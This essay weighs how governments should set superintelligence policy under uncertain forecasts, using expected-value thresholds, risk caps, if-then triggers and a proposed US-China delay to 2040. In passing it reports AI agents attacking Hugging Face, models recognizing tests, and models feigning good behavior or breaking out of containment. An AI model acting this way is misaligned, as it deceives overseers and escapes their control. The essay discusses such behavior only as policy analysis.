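Two officials who both put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 20% can still want opposite policies if one expects a few years of turmoil at worst and the other fears the end of humanity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against innovation differently. In the models in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster growth depends heavily on how much people dislike risk.

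### A rule for deciding

A measure is worth taking if the chance that the forecast is right, multiplied by the loss the measure would avert, exceeds what the measure costs. Suppose a testing program costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50 if superintelligence came soon (all the units in this section are invented). The program is worth having if the chance of that is above 2%, since 2% of 50 is 1. A moratorium that costs 30 and averts the same loss is worth having only if the chance is above 60%.

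| Chance that the forecast is right | Expected loss averted | Testing program, cost 1 | Moratorium, cost 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | No | No |
| 20% | 10 | Yes | No |
| 70% | 35 | Yes | Yes |

An official who puts the probability at 20% can therefore consistently pay for testing and oppose a moratorium like Lord Hunt's. A colleague who also estimates 20% but thinks the moratorium would avert a loss of 200 should support it, because it is then justified at any probability above 15%.

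A measure often averts much less than the loss people fear. Testing averts nothing unless somebody acts on the results. If a bad result had only a one-in-ten chance of stopping a dangerous model, the program would avert 5 units instead of 50, and its threshold would rise from 2% to 20%. Measures also overlap. If testing already averted 40 of the 50 units, a moratorium could avert only the other 10. With a cost of 30 units, the moratorium wouldn't be worth having even if superintelligence were certain.

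Some officials refuse to give a probability. They could instead choose the option they would regret less in its worst case. If they impose the moratorium and the forecast is wrong, they have wasted 30. If they don't and the forecast is right, they are 20 worse off than they could have been, so by this method they should not impose the moratorium. But this method recommends a measure only when it averts more than twice its cost, which is what the first rule recommends at a 50% chance, so officials who use it have still assumed a probability.

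### When waiting is an option

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but officials can usually wait. Suppose an official puts the chance that the forecast is right at 80%, so a moratorium now has an expected gain of 10 (40 averted, minus 30). If waiting a year would reveal for certain whether the forecast was right, and the moratorium would work as well then, waiting is better. The government would have an 80% chance of giving up 30 to avert a loss of 50, and would otherwise give up nothing, for an expected gain of 16.

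That result depends on how well late action works. If a moratorium imposed a year late averted only 35 units, waiting would gain only 4 units, so the official should act now. If acting late were impossible, waiting would gain nothing. AISI's directors warned in November that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way, and waiting is least useful in that case.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish between learning about a technology by scaling it up and learning by letting time pass. In their model, scaling up can't be reversed, so going slowly preserves the chance to stop if bad news arrives, but it delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good. They prove that a speed limit the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company has learned privately.

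Laws can be hard to reverse too, so irreversibility is a reason for caution about passing permanent laws on superintelligence as well as about building it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, applies the standard economic advice that an investor who can't recover an investment should demand more than break-even before making it, and may do better to run a small trial first to learn more. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban should need a stronger justification than a two-year program with an expiry date.

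### When nobody can estimate the loss

The loss from human extinction is hard to quantify, and a very large estimate makes the rule of multiplying a loss by its probability useless for setting spending. If the loss were a million units, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction would justify spending 100 units, and officials would have to approve almost anything labeled "safety". Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend every extra safety measure this way.

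Officials may not know how many units of loss to assign to extinction, but they can partly avoid that problem by calculating how large a loss would justify a moratorium. At a 5% chance, a moratorium that does 30 units of harm breaks even if it averts a loss of 600, which is 20 times as large. Officials can probably judge whether the outcome they fear is more than 20 times as bad as a moratorium.

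Another approach is to cap the risk instead of putting a value on it. The AI Futures Project has suggested a limit for each company, for example a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modeled a similar cap together with a promise not to delay AI by more than a year, about as long as a rival would need to catch up. The modeled takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, or up to 30 months with the delay.

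By the end of the takeoff, an unprotected AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if all of a company's computers did safety research and the research were as productive as assumed. If it were less than 57% as productive, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises. One policy that does keep them puts safety research first and development second. It reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

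These inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, so the 8% and 75% don't deserve much trust. The more useful finding is that officials still have to estimate something under a cap. They no longer have to estimate how much harm a catastrophe would do, but they have to know how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured either.

The precautionary principle is a legal principle for cases where science can't settle how large a risk is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI's existential threat is such a case and could in theory call for precautionary regulation. It also discusses whether the principle requires governments to act or merely allows them to. If it only allows action, officials still need some way to decide whether to act.

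### The costs of believing too readily

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, September 2023) is an early account of what governments could lose by taking these forecasts too seriously. Politicians have limited time and political capital, so focusing on a hypothetical system may leave them with less of both to address harms people already suffer. The voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated applied only to models more powerful than any that existed. When Altman proposed licensing to Congress, he said it was "not for what these models are capable of today", and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

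O'Shaughnessy also worried that fear of superintelligence would justify expensive policies, such as licenses for training advanced models, which small companies and open-source developers would struggle to get. He expected decisions to move to security bodies, where civil rights groups are not represented.

Progress since the essay was published has gone against two claims in its technical half, most clearly in mathematics. O'Shaughnessy thought people still played the central role in AI's scientific discoveries, and he doubted that more data and computing would keep improving AI without new breakthroughs. His complaint that models make up facts still holds.

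His record on policy is mixed. Congress has not required licenses for training, and the state laws mainly require disclosure. The British safety summit he criticized for its narrow focus led to the International AI Safety Report, which also covers jobs. But he was largely right about security bodies. Trump's June order gave the National Security Agency a central role in reviewing new models. The reason was models' existing hacking ability, though, so officials would probably have done the same without any belief in superintelligence.

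A government might also waste public money subsidizing data centers for a boom that never comes, or cut climate monitoring because it expects AI to do the job, as Donovan feared. Sarma and colleagues add that poorly designed rules could hold back the use of AI for defense, and that nobody can count the innovations never pursued.

Governments that wrongly believe these forecasts could also do harm, even if superintelligence is impossible. Kannegieter argued in 2024 that leaders who think a battle for superintelligence will be over in a few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it. He compared this to the red scares and to the domino theory that helped take the United States into Vietnam. He feared moves such as nationalizing the labs and shutting out foreign researchers. A rival that believed the same forecast might sabotage American data centers before it was too late.

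False alarms also reduce trust. Suppose an emergency order to shut down a model averts a loss of 50 units if everyone obeys, but after one false alarm only half do, so it averts 25. If the next alarm has a 20% chance of being real, the false alarm has cut the expected benefit of the next order from 10 units to 5, in addition to any losses from the needless shutdown. Officials can limit the damage by giving probabilities, because a minister who announces a 20% chance of an emergency is not proved wrong if nothing happens.

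### The costs of believing too late

A government that is convinced too late has to improvise, as Lutnick did in June 2026. He had no law designed for dangerous AI, so he used export controls, and everyone lost access to two Anthropic models. A tested procedure would probably have been narrower and easier to challenge.

Governments without legal powers also leave the biggest decisions to companies. OpenAI decided for itself to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic chose the length of its own delay. Both decisions may have been sensible, but neither company was required to consider the interests of people who aren't its customers or shareholders.

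Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for visible effects on jobs before making policy for workers, but only if the means of responding already exist. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programs and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and set up. If AI displaced office workers within 18 months, a government that only then started building these programs would be helping people long after they needed it.

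*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. A government that insisted on seeing the damage first would have acted later. The comparison helps most with slow, measurable harms. It helps less with superintelligence, because nobody can test one on a small scale the way chemists could test a gas's effect on ozone.

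Sarma and colleagues suggest that people overlook the costs of preparing too much because those costs are spread out and delayed, while a failure to prepare is obvious to everyone. That is true after a disaster. Before one, an official sees the budget for a testing agency and hears from the companies it would inconvenience, while the disaster is only a forecast. The bias could therefore be toward preparing too much or too little.

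### Measures that make sense under either belief

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which writers from both sides listed what they agreed on. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check models during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to have enough expertise to follow the industry. They also agreed that a company should not be able to automate its research and improve its AI very rapidly in secret.

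Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast proved wrong within a year, at least in mathematics. Neither side's recommendations depended on it, which is a good sign for policies meant to work even when forecasts are wrong.

Testing capacity is the least controversial of these measures, but a test can't prove that a model lacks an ability. A different prompt or an extra tool might bring it out, and some models can recognize a test. A clean result could therefore make officials feel safer than they should. Testing also requires access to unreleased models and a government willing to act on the results.

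Incident reporting is cheap and would help with ordinary failures as well as rogue agents, but it relies on companies to notice incidents and admit to them. A developer with poor monitoring would report fewer incidents than a careful one, so officials who punished high numbers would reward poor monitoring. Detailed reports could also give attackers useful information. Reporting works only for harms that leave time to learn from them.

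**Rules triggered by measured abilities** are more ambitious. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes rules under which a developer must delay a model that has ability X until protections Y are in place. In its main example, ability X is coaching someone with no relevant expertise through building a chemical or biological weapon. The threshold might be a 10% chance of success for such a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months. The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such help, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

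Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They might watch volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or quiz the model on biology. The quiz is much easier than the real task, so a model that fails it is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Developers can leave a margin for error by adding protections when a model gets close to the threshold.

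The rule is attractive because people don't have to agree on when the ability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year expects the rule to take effect then, while someone who never expects it thinks the rule will require little more than the tests.

A trigger can also make an expensive measure worthwhile at a low probability. For the official who put the chance of superintelligence at 20%, a moratorium costing 30 was a bad idea. Suppose a trigger would go off in 90% of the worlds where superintelligence was coming and 10% of those where it wasn't. Out of 100 worlds, it would go off in 18 of the first kind and 8 of the second. Once it had gone off, the chance that superintelligence was coming would be 18 out of 26, or 69%, which is above the moratorium's 60% threshold. If false alarms were twice as common, the chance would be only 53%, and the moratorium would again cost too much. So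 a trigger helps only if it is accurate enough and goes off in time.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six abilities that might serve as triggers. But Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires" because they think abilities are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, and policy hardly changed.

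*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It describes triggers people might have written in 2020, such as a model that feigns good behavior or breaks out of containment in a toy example, and argues that governments should now do what those rules would have required. Some of those triggers would have been poor, since a model can break out of a toy environment without being able to hurt anyone. Still, if officials reconsider every threshold once a model crosses it, they don't have a rule. A reasonable compromise is an automatic but modest first response, such as a 30-day halt and an outside review, with the larger decision left to people.

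*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) supports acting on preliminary test results when a harm could spread exponentially. This would reduce the risk of acting too late but would also produce more false alarms, and false alarms made the moratorium too expensive in the example.

Enforcement is also difficult. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which frees a company if a rival without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. The leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one reckless competitor might free all the others from their commitments. The paper predicted that lawmakers could base regulations on tested commitments in about two years. About two years have now passed, and the companies still set most of the thresholds themselves.

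### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The most demanding proposal came in July 2026 from the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the delay would work:

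1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centers use. The group thinks they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to declared data centers, where each side can inspect the other's.
4. Companies keep developing AI under a ceiling on its abilities, which both governments raise at the same time.
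5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as good as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about their research except the model weights, as Axios' *First look* reports. If the deal collapsed, the governments would destroy the data centers built under it, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more computing power than the old one.

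The delay has limits. Alexander warns that arms treaties rarely last; the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence in a little over a decade, and better methods will eventually let people train dangerous AI on modest hardware. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the planners say they disagreed about secret projects and remain quite unsure about them.

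In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo, one of the planners, said the group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. He sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen, but he supports it because he thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. Someone who shares that view would think the plan removes most of the danger. An official who puts the danger at 5% would find a plan with a 15% risk absurd, though that official would presumably also expect the plan to be safer than Kokotajlo does.

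The plan would do harm if the forecasts were wrong, although Alexander writes that if AI is heading only for modest innovations in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". A ceiling that no model reached would have little effect, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the inspection equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data center. But in the scenario, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. Companies that had to publish their methods would also have less reason to invest in new ones, and the United States would have given up its lead over China for nothing.

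If the forecasts are right, change would still be rapid during the slowdown. The scenario has the economy roughly doubling every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036 or 2037. Customers would lose much less than the word "slowdown" suggests, and labor ministries would still face an emergency.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* draws criticism from both sides. Semafor reports that supporters of faster development dismiss the fear behind the plan. In the comments on a forum copy, one critic argued that publishing research would help someone find a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, where inspectors would never find it. Defenders replied that the plan tries to slow work on such methods, and that if researchers were banned from sharing ideas, the public would find it harder to judge whether an AI is safe. The critic's worry is serious because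 the plan lets computing power keep growing, so a sudden improvement in methods would have more hardware to run on.

The plan may also start too late. In it, a president makes the decision in 2028 or 2029, and Alexander says the inspection technology needs one to two years of work. By November 2026 the same group thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One of his examples is a rule requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Congress could pass this rule without waiting for a treaty.
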